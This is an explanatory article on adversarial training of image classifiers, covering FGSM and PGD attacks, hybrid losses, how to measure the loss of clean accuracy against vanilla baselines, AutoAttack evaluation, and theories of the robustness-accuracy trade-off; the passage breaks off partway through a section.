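# Preserving clean accuracy in adversarial training

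## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered to make that model fail. This makes the model harder to fool but usually less accurate on unaltered inputs, and researchers have spent years trying to reduce this loss of accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still ranks adversarial training among the most effective ways to make a network robust, because stronger attacks later defeated most of the alternatives, but it also describes the lost accuracy as an obstacle to using the method in real products.

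An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They constructed one from every image they tried, on every network they studied, with changes a person could hardly see.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attacker is allowed to make. In most image research, it limits the change to each pixel value separately. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value at once by up to 8. In notation, the limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the list of changes and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest one.

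Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and perturbation budget ε. A robust accuracy figure means little without both, because a weak attack misses adversarial examples that a stronger one would find.

### A worked example

Even a linear classifier can have adversarial examples. For example, a classifier might take four pixel values between 0 and 1, multiply each by a weight, and add the products to get a score. It answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. With weights (2, −3, 1, −2), it correctly classifies the class A image (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2), because the score is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.4.

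An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can change each pixel by up to 0.1. The attacker wants to raise the loss, which measures how wrong the model is and which training tries to lower. If the classifier is a logistic regression, its loss on an image of class A is ln(1 + e^(−score)), which is 0.513 here. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is (−0.80, 1.20, −0.40, 0.80), which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker uses only the signs of these values and moves each pixel the full 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss.

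| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | |
| Original image | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Change | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Perturbed image | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

The answer flips to B and the loss rises to 0.913. The score fell by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, which is the largest drop possible within the budget. Random noise is far less effective. Of the sixteen ways to move each of the four pixels up or down by 0.1, only two push the score below zero.

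Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this arithmetic explains why large networks are so fragile. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the attack shifts the score by ε × m × n, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though the budget for each input stays fixed. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. At ε = 8/255 and an average absolute weight of 0.05, the shift is about 4.8, compared with about 0.006 for four inputs.

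Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are built from parts that behave almost linearly, because such parts are easier to train. They therefore applied the same formula, x + ε × sign(gradient), to deep networks and called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one such step at ε = 0.25 made a network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed images. The step gives the exact worst case for a linear model but only approximates it for a deep network, because the gradient at the starting image describes how the loss changes nearby and may be misleading further away.

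### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss, and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights that keep even this worst-case loss low. The formula is appealing because success would guarantee that no allowed δ fools the model, since the loss would be low even at the worst one.

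In the linear example the inner maximum has an exact answer, 0.913, and training can lower it either by raising the score or by shrinking the weights. To survive the attack, an image of class A needs a score above 0.8, where a score just above zero used to be enough. For a deep network there is no such closed answer. Mądry and his co-authors approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss:

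1. Start at a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image, using the true label.
3. Move every pixel by a small step η in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project: return any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value, and clip it to the valid pixel range.
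5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Each round computes x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + η × sign(∇L(θ, x_t, y))), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and Π is the projection in step 4. FGSM is a single round with η = ε and no random start.

For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry's group trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) used ten steps with the same budget in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*. More steps bring diminishing returns. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) ran twenty steps of a quarter of ε each on small greyscale pictures of clothing and found that the loss levelled off before the last step.

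Experiments are needed to judge how close PGD comes to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies only on gradients, though they acknowledged that PGD might miss isolated, much worse perturbations. Evaluators now often add AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is stronger than a short PGD run.

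The training loop wraps around the attack:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, keeping the original labels.
4. Update the weights to lower that loss.
5. Throw the perturbed images away and draw the next batch.

Adversarial training recomputes the perturbations at every step instead of adding a fixed set of altered images to the training data. Each update changes the network, so an altered image that it misclassified before the update may be classified correctly afterward.

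Step 4 treats the attacker's choice as fixed while the weights change, so it needs some justification as a way to make progress on the min-max problem. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient taken at the attacker's best perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In Mądry's experiments, the adversarial loss still fell steadily throughout training.

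Ten PGD steps add ten gradient calculations to every update of the weights, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. Training against a one-step attack avoids most of this extra computation, but it can leave the network vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against a one-step attack. At a budget of 16/255, the network classified 73.9% of images correctly under that attack but 1.5% under a multi-step version.

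A related failure, called catastrophic overfitting, can begin abruptly during training. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how accuracy under PGD can drop to nearly zero within a few passes through the data while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. The network has learned to handle one particular perturbation and little else.

### The hybrid loss

Mądry's objective contains no term for clean images. The network sees only perturbed ones, and any clean accuracy it has is a by-product. Hybrid training puts the clean images back:

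hybrid loss = α × clean loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss

At α = 1, the adversarial term vanishes and the formula describes ordinary training, which produces what is called a vanilla model. At α = 0, only the adversarial term remains, as in Mądry's method. Between these values, a higher α gives more weight to the clean loss and less to the adversarial loss. In the four-pixel example, the clean loss was 0.513 and the adversarial loss was 0.913, so α = 0.5 gives a hybrid loss of 0.713.

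The usual choice of α = 0.5 was a first guess by Goodfellow and colleagues, who found that it worked and saw no need to try others. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, kept the value to match earlier work, and Durgule used it again in 2026. Kurakin and colleagues gave clean images more weight. They perturbed 16 of the 32 images in each batch and gave the perturbed images a relative weight of 0.3, which corresponds to an α of about 0.77.

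α weights losses and not accuracies. Equal weights do not promise equal attention to the two goals, because the adversarial loss is normally the larger and so has more room to fall.

Batch normalization, a standard component of image networks, behaves differently when clean and perturbed images share a batch. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced it to speed up training. For each feature, the layer subtracts the mean of the values across the batch and divides by their standard deviation. For example, the values 2, 2, 6 and 6 have mean 4 and standard deviation 2, so they become −1, −1, 1 and 1. The layer then multiplies the results by a scale γ and adds an offset β, so γ = 3 and β = 1 would turn them into −2, −2, 4 and 4. The network learns γ and β by gradient descent, like its other weights, but the mean and standard deviation are statistics measured from the images in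 the batch. At test time there may be no batch to measure, so the layer uses fixed averages of the statistics from training. A network trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed images therefore normalizes every image by the statistics of the mixture, which is why some later methods give the two kinds of image separate normalization layers.

### From regularizer to defence

The earliest experiments showed no loss of clean accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network for MNIST on a mix of the original training data and a pool of adversarial examples, part of which they continually replaced with new ones. Its test error on clean digits was below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size that relied on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. But producing each adversarial example required a slow optimization, which ruled out larger trials.

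FGSM removed that obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adversarial training chiefly as a regularizer, a technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. It reduced a network's clean error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%. It also made the model more resistant to attack, reducing error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left that error between 86% and 90%, so the gain came from the direction of the perturbation, not from noise itself. Based on their analysis of logistic regression, they also warned that if a model already struggles to fit its training data, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

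Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 78.4% to 77.6%, whereas it can raise accuracy on small datasets. They attributed the difference to its effect as a regularizer. Regularization helps on a small dataset, where overfitting is the main source of error, but even strong models of the time made many errors on ImageNet's training set, so further regularization did more harm than good. They still recommended adversarial training wherever security was a concern, because the loss in accuracy was small.

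The drop in clean accuracy on ImageNet was small partly because the defence was weak. Mądry and colleagues trained only for resistance to attack, replacing the one-step attack with PGD and removing the clean loss. On CIFAR-10, one of their networks reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network reached 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The dataset, the attack and the weighting of the loss all differ from the ImageNet experiment, so the larger drop has no single cause. However, their method gave robustness to multi-step attacks, which one-step training had not.

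Later work on smaller networks shows the same pattern. In slides on their 2024 method, Waseda and colleagues compare two versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that many studies use as a test bed, on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.17% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 82.45% | 50.04% |

Without adversarial training, the attack succeeds on every test image. Adversarial training protects half of the images but lowers clean accuracy by 11.72 percentage points. On the 10,000 clean test images, the adversarially trained model makes 1,755 mistakes, about three times the vanilla model's 583. The slides do not name the attack used to measure robust accuracy. In the accompanying paper, Waseda and colleagues report 83.77% clean accuracy and 42.42% accuracy under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

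## How to measure the loss of clean accuracy

Waseda and colleagues could put the loss at 11.72 percentage points because they set a vanilla ResNet-18 beside the adversarially trained one. Few papers on adversarial training do this. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, points out that they usually give the clean and robust accuracy of a new model and compare both with earlier robust models, so a reader cannot tell what the robustness cost. Bunzel writes the missing number as a gap:

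Δ_clean(m, r) = a_m − r

Here a_m is the clean accuracy of the robust model m, and r is the accuracy of a vanilla baseline. A negative gap means that the robust model is the less accurate of the two on clean images. A careful measurement takes five steps:

1. Choose the vanilla baseline. The cleanest choice is a network with the same architecture, training data and schedule, trained without the adversarial perturbations.
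2. Fix the perturbation budget ε and the way of measuring it, and keep both the same for every model in the comparison.
3. Measure the clean accuracy of both models on the same test images.
4. Measure robust accuracy with a strong attack such as AutoAttack. If any part of the defence could hinder a standard attack, add an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs with knowledge of the whole defence.
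5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and report the mean and standard deviation of both accuracies.

### One model, three baselines

Standardly trained baselines are easy to find, but it is also easy to choose a bad one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. One CIFAR-10 entry, from the 2023 paper *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, is a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times the usual width. Its clean accuracy is 92.44%, which means 756 mistakes on the 10,000 unattacked test images, and its robust accuracy is 67.31% at ε = 8/255.

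| Vanilla baseline | Accuracy | Gap | Baseline's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 listed by RobustBench | 94.78% | −2.34 | 522 |
| WideResNet-28-10 as originally published | 96.00% | −3.56 | 400 |
| Best vanilla model in VanillaBench | 99.50% | −7.06 | 50 |

The robust model's clean accuracy is two points below the first baseline's and seven points below the last's, and it makes 1.4 times as many mistakes as the first and 15 times as many as the last. The first two baselines share an architecture but still differ by 1.22 points, presumably because their developers trained them differently. To measure the effect of adversarial training on a network, researchers should use a baseline like these two, preferably one they have trained themselves. Someone choosing a classifier to deploy will find the 99.50% baseline more useful, since that is the accuracy they would be giving up.

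Even the −2.34 figure reflects a difference in training data as well as the effect of adversarial training. The robust network also learned from 20 million synthetic images that the vanilla network did not have, and a fair comparison would train both networks on them.

Comparing models with different architectures can hide the loss of clean accuracy entirely. On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues list a robust Swin-L, a large vision transformer, with 78.92% clean accuracy. The only vanilla model in their list is a ResNet-50, a much smaller network, with 76.52%. Comparing these two models would suggest that robustness increases clean accuracy by 2.40 points. But a robust ResNet-50 in the same list has 64.02%, 12.50 points below the vanilla ResNet-50.

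### VanillaBench

Bunzel computed such gaps for 186 models from RobustBench in four tracks, the leaderboard's term for combinations of dataset and budget. Three use the ℓ∞ limit on each pixel value: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255, and ImageNet at 4/255. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. The fourth track uses CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, which caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This threat is milder, because an attacker who changes all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, more than three times what this track allows.

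Bunzel took the vanilla accuracies of the best model, the median model and the median of the top ten from Papers with Code, a website that collected published benchmark results. Each was taken with and without models that used extra training data. A year-matched baseline is the accuracy of the best vanilla model that existed when the robust model appeared. For the architecture-matched baseline, Bunzel used the vanilla accuracy of each robust model's own architecture, or of a related one, called a proxy, if nobody had published that figure.

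| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

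On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit, matching the architecture removes about a third of the gap to the best model, the part that comes from comparing older or smaller networks with the strongest vanilla ones. Matching the year changes almost nothing, because the best vanilla results on CIFAR date from 2019 and 2020 and no later entry in the list has beaten them. The median is a less reliable reference than it may seem, because the ImageNet leaderboard's 105 vanilla entries range from 38.1% to 91.0% and include models that learned from only one or a few examples, while each CIFAR leaderboard has only 20 to 22 entries.

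The most robust models lose less clean accuracy than the average robust model, but the ten most robust on each track still trail the best vanilla model by 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit, 13.06 on ImageNet and 21.21 on CIFAR-100. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. Some of that rise must come from larger architectures, since the early models are mostly ResNets and the later ones are mostly transformers and modern convolutional networks.

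A small gap means little without the model's robust accuracy. Among the exact matches on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit, the smallest gap is −2.18 points, for a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy and, according to RobustBench, 1.35% robust accuracy. Three other models in the same list have robust accuracies below 0.3% and clean accuracies of 89% to 94%. They are effectively vanilla models, and including them makes the average loss of clean accuracy look smaller. At the other extreme, a five-layer network trails the best vanilla model by 54.77 points. Its developers trained it so that they could prove its robustness mathematically, which is a much harder goal.

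### What the VanillaBench averages can support

Of the 184 architecture matches, 94 use proxies, which are not always similar enough for a fair comparison. For example, Bunzel compares robust WideResNet-70-16 models with a vanilla WideResNet-40-8, a smaller network with 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10. One robust model on the ℓ2 track exceeds that accuracy by 0.40 points, but it might not beat a vanilla network of its own size.

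The proxy figures for CIFAR-100 appear to contain an error. Bunzel reports that a robust WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy falls 20.21 points short of its proxy, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it is hardly credible for CIFAR-100, where the median vanilla model reaches 90.95% and the larger WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75%. The largest architecture-matched gap on the track, −34.48, implies the same baseline. The mean gap of −17.47 is therefore probably too large, and the −13.96 from exact matches is safer, though it is based on ten models.

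A smaller problem with the ImageNet average is that Bunzel seems to have counted the vanilla ResNet-50 as one of the 30 robust models. The list that Croce and colleagues publish has 30 entries, including this network, and the mean clean accuracy of all 30 is 73.12%, exactly Bunzel's mean for the robust models. Counting the vanilla network as robust would also explain the only positive gap on the track, +0.39. Without it, the mean architecture-matched gap would be about −8.8.

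Extra data complicates the comparison for both robust and vanilla models. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used additional real images, and many others used synthetic ones, which RobustBench does not count as extra data. For the vanilla models, the filter for extra data seems to have little effect. The best ImageNet score is 91.00% with or without the filter, and it comes from CoCa, an image-text model trained on far more than ImageNet.

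VanillaBench also stops at 2024, because RobustBench does. In April 2026, the newest entries on the RobustBench board for CIFAR-10 still dated from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the same 2024 model first. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from a large vision transformer trained mostly on synthetic images, which reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is 3.74 points below that of Bunzel's best vanilla model, while the ten most robust models in VanillaBench average 5.85 points below. On CIFAR-100 it reached 82.45% clean accuracy, a gap of 13.63 points. Measuring the gap between models with the same architecture would require a vanilla transformer trained on the same images.

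The RobustBench leaderboard was incomplete even for 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet for a model with a billion parameters, compared with 59.68% for the highest entry on the leaderboard.

### What AutoAttack runs

Clean accuracy can be measured without an attack, but losing some of it is worthwhile only if the robustness gained is real. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack (*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, 2020) because evaluators often tuned their attacks badly or were misled by gradient masking. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. PGD, which follows the gradient to increase the loss, then moves in the wrong direction or not at all, so the model looks more robust than it is.

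AutoAttack combines four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size as it goes, whereas ordinary PGD keeps the step that the evaluator picked.
2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which pushes the image towards particular wrong classes in turn.
3. Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that carries the image into another class.
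4. Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It reads the model's output scores and never uses a gradient.

The second loss, DLR, addresses a weakness of the first, cross-entropy. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the network's answer, but it makes the cross-entropy loss so small that the computer rounds it and its gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. In its basic form, the DLR loss is the negative of the correct class's score minus the highest other score, divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. In this example, it is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

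An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly after every attack, so adding an attack can lower robust accuracy but never raise it. Croce and colleagues demonstrate this on 50 CIFAR-10 images. Their example model classified 46 of them correctly without an attack and 29 under ordinary PGD. The first Auto-PGD attack left 27, and the second left 26.

According to the review in *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences and found that the reported robust accuracy was more than 10 points too high for many of them.

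Even AutoAttack can be too weak. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds an operation to an adversarially trained network. Under AutoAttack, it seems to raise the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 model from 73.71% to 75.28%. But RobustBench also records an adaptive attack that replaces the added operation with a smoother one when computing gradients, and this attack lowers the figure to 73.10%, below that of the model without MeanSparse. Bunzel relied on the AutoAttack figures and named a MeanSparse model as the most robust on each of the four tracks. Under the strongest known attacks, all of these models lose first place. Their clean accuracies don't change, so their gaps don't either.

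Croce and colleagues admit a defence to the leaderboard only if its gradients are generally not zero, it gives the same output each time for the same input, and it does not run an optimization loop while it classifies. For defences that don't meet these conditions, a standard attack is likely to overstate robustness, so an adaptive attack is essential.

### The AutoAugment re-test

AutoAugment shows how testing with a weak attack can make a modest improvement look impressive. It is a combination of image transformations, such as rotations and colour changes, that an automatic search selected for ordinary training. In 2022, Tack and colleagues reported that combining it with adversarial training greatly improved robustness. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, repeated the training with the same settings and measured robustness every ten passes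 through the data, using both ten-step PGD and AutoAttack.

The same gain appeared under PGD. Under AutoAttack, a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, reached 48.71% robust accuracy with AutoAugment, against 48.21% for a baseline that only flipped and cropped the images. On a narrower network, AutoAugment did worse than the baseline, with 43.28% against 45.11%. PGD was also a misleading guide to which stage of training was best. The version of the narrow network with the highest accuracy under PGD had 42.62% under AutoAttack, less than the version at the end of training.

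The remaining difference of 0.50 points is too small to count as a gain. Both figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.22 points for AutoAugment and 0.57 for the baseline, so the difference could easily come from the random seeds.

The comparison also depends on when training stops. The baseline's robust accuracy of 48.21% comes from its best checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training. By the end of training, its robust accuracy had fallen to 42.46%, while its clean accuracy had risen from 82.50% to 83.99%. AutoAugment would appear to add 6.25 points of robust accuracy when compared with that final checkpoint, but the gain is 0.94 points when the best checkpoints of both are compared. Evaluators should therefore report how they chose the checkpoint and take both accuracies from the same one, so that they don't pair the clean accuracy of one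 network with the robust accuracy of another.

### Seeds and sample size

Researchers commonly use at least three seeds. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for example, reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 46.95% ± 0.54 over three seeds for one PGD-trained network. In Li and Spratling's experiments, the standard deviation of clean accuracy was usually below 0.6 points but exceeded 1.5 in a few cases, which is larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

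Testing on a limited number of images also adds uncertainty. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, this is 0.5 points for the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. AutoAttack is slow, so researchers often use fewer images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses 1,024, which raises the standard error to about 1.6 points. The RobustBench demonstration uses 50, which raises it to about 7 points. The example model scores 52% in that demonstration and 59.53% on the leaderboard. Shortcuts can also bias the result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* runs three attacks instead of four on a quarter of the CIFAR test images, and its robust accuracies are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench.

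### Losses in particular classes

An average over the test set can hide a large loss in a few classes. If nine of ten equally common classes lose 1 point of accuracy each and the tenth loses 21, the average loss is only 3 points. A user who mostly needs the tenth class would see a much larger loss than that.

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured the loss of clean accuracy on the thousand classes of ImageNet. They fine-tuned a vanilla ResNet-50 for ten epochs on adversarial examples from ten-step PGD, with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). The mean clean error rose from 20.87% to 32.17%, so clean accuracy fell by 11.30 points. The standard deviation of the error across classes also rose, from 15.65 to 17.78 points.

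If every class had lost the same 11.30 points, the standard deviation across classes would have stayed at 15.65 points. It rose by 2.13 points, so the losses varied between classes with a standard deviation of at least 2.13 points, and possibly much more. Faulty labels do not explain the pattern, because it also appears on a version of the test set with re-checked labels, which allow several correct answers per image. On that version, the mean error rose from 19.43% to 29.00% and the standard deviation from 12.78 to 15.24 points.

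The standard deviation does not identify which classes lose accuracy, and it could stay the same while some classes gained and others lost. The remedy is to compute the gap for each class, using the same vanilla baseline, and to report the worst classes along with the mean. This needs no further training or attacks, but it needs enough images. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so at 80% accuracy the standard error for one class is about 6 points, and a drop in that class may be partly chance. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the standard error at the same accuracy is about 1.3 points.

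## Why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why a robust model has lower clean accuracy than its vanilla baseline. The explanations differ on whether more data or better training could remove the gap.

| Explanation | Expected effect of more training data | Remedy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in the data: some patterns that help on clean images are easy for an attacker to reverse | The loss remains | A compromise between the two accuracies, or a smaller budget |
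| Too little data: the network fits the perturbed images in a way that misleads it elsewhere | The loss shrinks towards zero | More images, labelled or unlabelled |
| Training methods that fall short: a good robust classifier exists, but current methods miss it | The loss may shrink, but better methods could also remove it | Regularization, new architectures, new losses |
| Perturbations that change the true label | The loss remains | A smaller budget, or one that varies between images |

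More than one of these can apply to the same dataset.

### Conflict in the data

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed artificial data on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
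- Each of d weak features is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. The sign of a single weak feature is right only about 52% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99.99% of the time. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

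An attacker with a budget of ε = 2η = 0.08 can subtract 0.08y from every weak feature. This moves their mean from 0.04y to −0.04y, the mean for the opposite class, so the averaging classifier is almost always wrong. The attacker can't reverse the sign of the strong feature, because that would take a budget of more than 1.

This problem affects every possible classifier, not just the averaging one. Let u be a classifier's error rate on clean examples whose strong feature agrees with the label, and v its error rate on those whose strong feature disagrees, both averaged over the two labels. Then:

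clean error = p × u + (1 − p) × v

After the attack, the weak features look like those of class −y. If the strong feature equals y, the example is indistinguishable from a clean example of class −y with a misleading strong feature. The classifier answers −y to such examples except in a share v of cases, so it gives the right answer, y, with probability v. If the strong feature equals −y, the example looks like a typical member of class −y, and the classifier is right with probability u. So:

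accuracy under this attack = p × v + (1 − p) × u

A classifier with very high clean accuracy needs a small v, and the same small v ruins its accuracy under attack. Because p is at least 0.5, the second expression is never more than p/(1 − p) times the first. For a clean accuracy of 1 − δ, this gives the bound:

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A clean accuracy of 99% (δ = 1%) therefore caps robust accuracy at 19%, a clean accuracy of 96% caps it at 76%, and a clean accuracy of 95% caps it at 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches this last cap. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier on these data produces this solution, which lowers clean accuracy by almost five points. More examples would not help, because the bound applies to the whole distribution.

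If real images behave like this, hybrid training should raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found roughly this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Filling half of each batch with clean images raised the robust network's clean accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72%, compared with 92.20% for the vanilla network, and lowered its robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. However, adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, clean accuracy was 99.36% with adversarial training and 99.31% for the vanilla network.

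Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that the attacker in this model does not produce proper adversarial examples. The numbers above support this objection. After the attack, the weak features typically favour the opposite class by odds of about 80 trillion to one, which overwhelms the strong feature's 19 to one, so anyone who knew how the data arose would give the altered example the other label. The reply is that what an image shows is decided by people, not by the data distribution. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that classifiers may beat people on some benchmarks by using brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, an attacker can reverse those patterns while the picture still looks the same to a person.

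### Fragile features in real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such patterns in real images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the image's label y, which is +1 or −1, so that the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image. A useful feature that fails this second test is called "non-robust". In the artificial data above, the weak features are non-robust because the attack takes each one's average from 0.04 to −0.04. The strong feature is robustly useful because its average only falls from 0.90 to 0.82.

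To test whether fragile features help on ordinary images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They chose a target class for each training image.
2. They perturbed the image slightly until a vanilla network assigned it to the target class.
3. They relabelled the image with the target class, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

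On CIFAR-10, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy when the targets were random. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%. In a stricter version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible content of the training images pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The network still reached 43.7%. It must have learned from the perturbations, so they contain patterns that also occur in unaltered images and help classify them.

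The experiment proves that useful fragile features exist and that networks learn them in ordinary training. It does not prove that ignoring them must lower accuracy, because the robust features might be enough on their own. Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial data on which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Some adversarial examples also do not depend on fragile features, and instead exploit blind spots in one particular network's weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs". Removing such blind spots need not lower clean accuracy, since they do not help the network on clean images.

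Where clean accuracy and robustness really do conflict, the developer has to choose a compromise. One way is to use the TRADES loss, which has a single coefficient that balances the two. Another is to give clean and robust classification some weights of their own, following the two-task hypothesis that they are separate tasks.

### Too little data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found that clean accuracy can fall even when accuracy and robustness do not conflict. In their construction, a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists and the extra training points are correctly labeled, yet adding those points increases clean error.

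Their simplest example is a linear regression with three inputs and true weights (1, 0, 1). There are fewer training points than weights, so many sets of weights fit the data. The learner picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, much as training a large network favors some of the many solutions that fit its training data.

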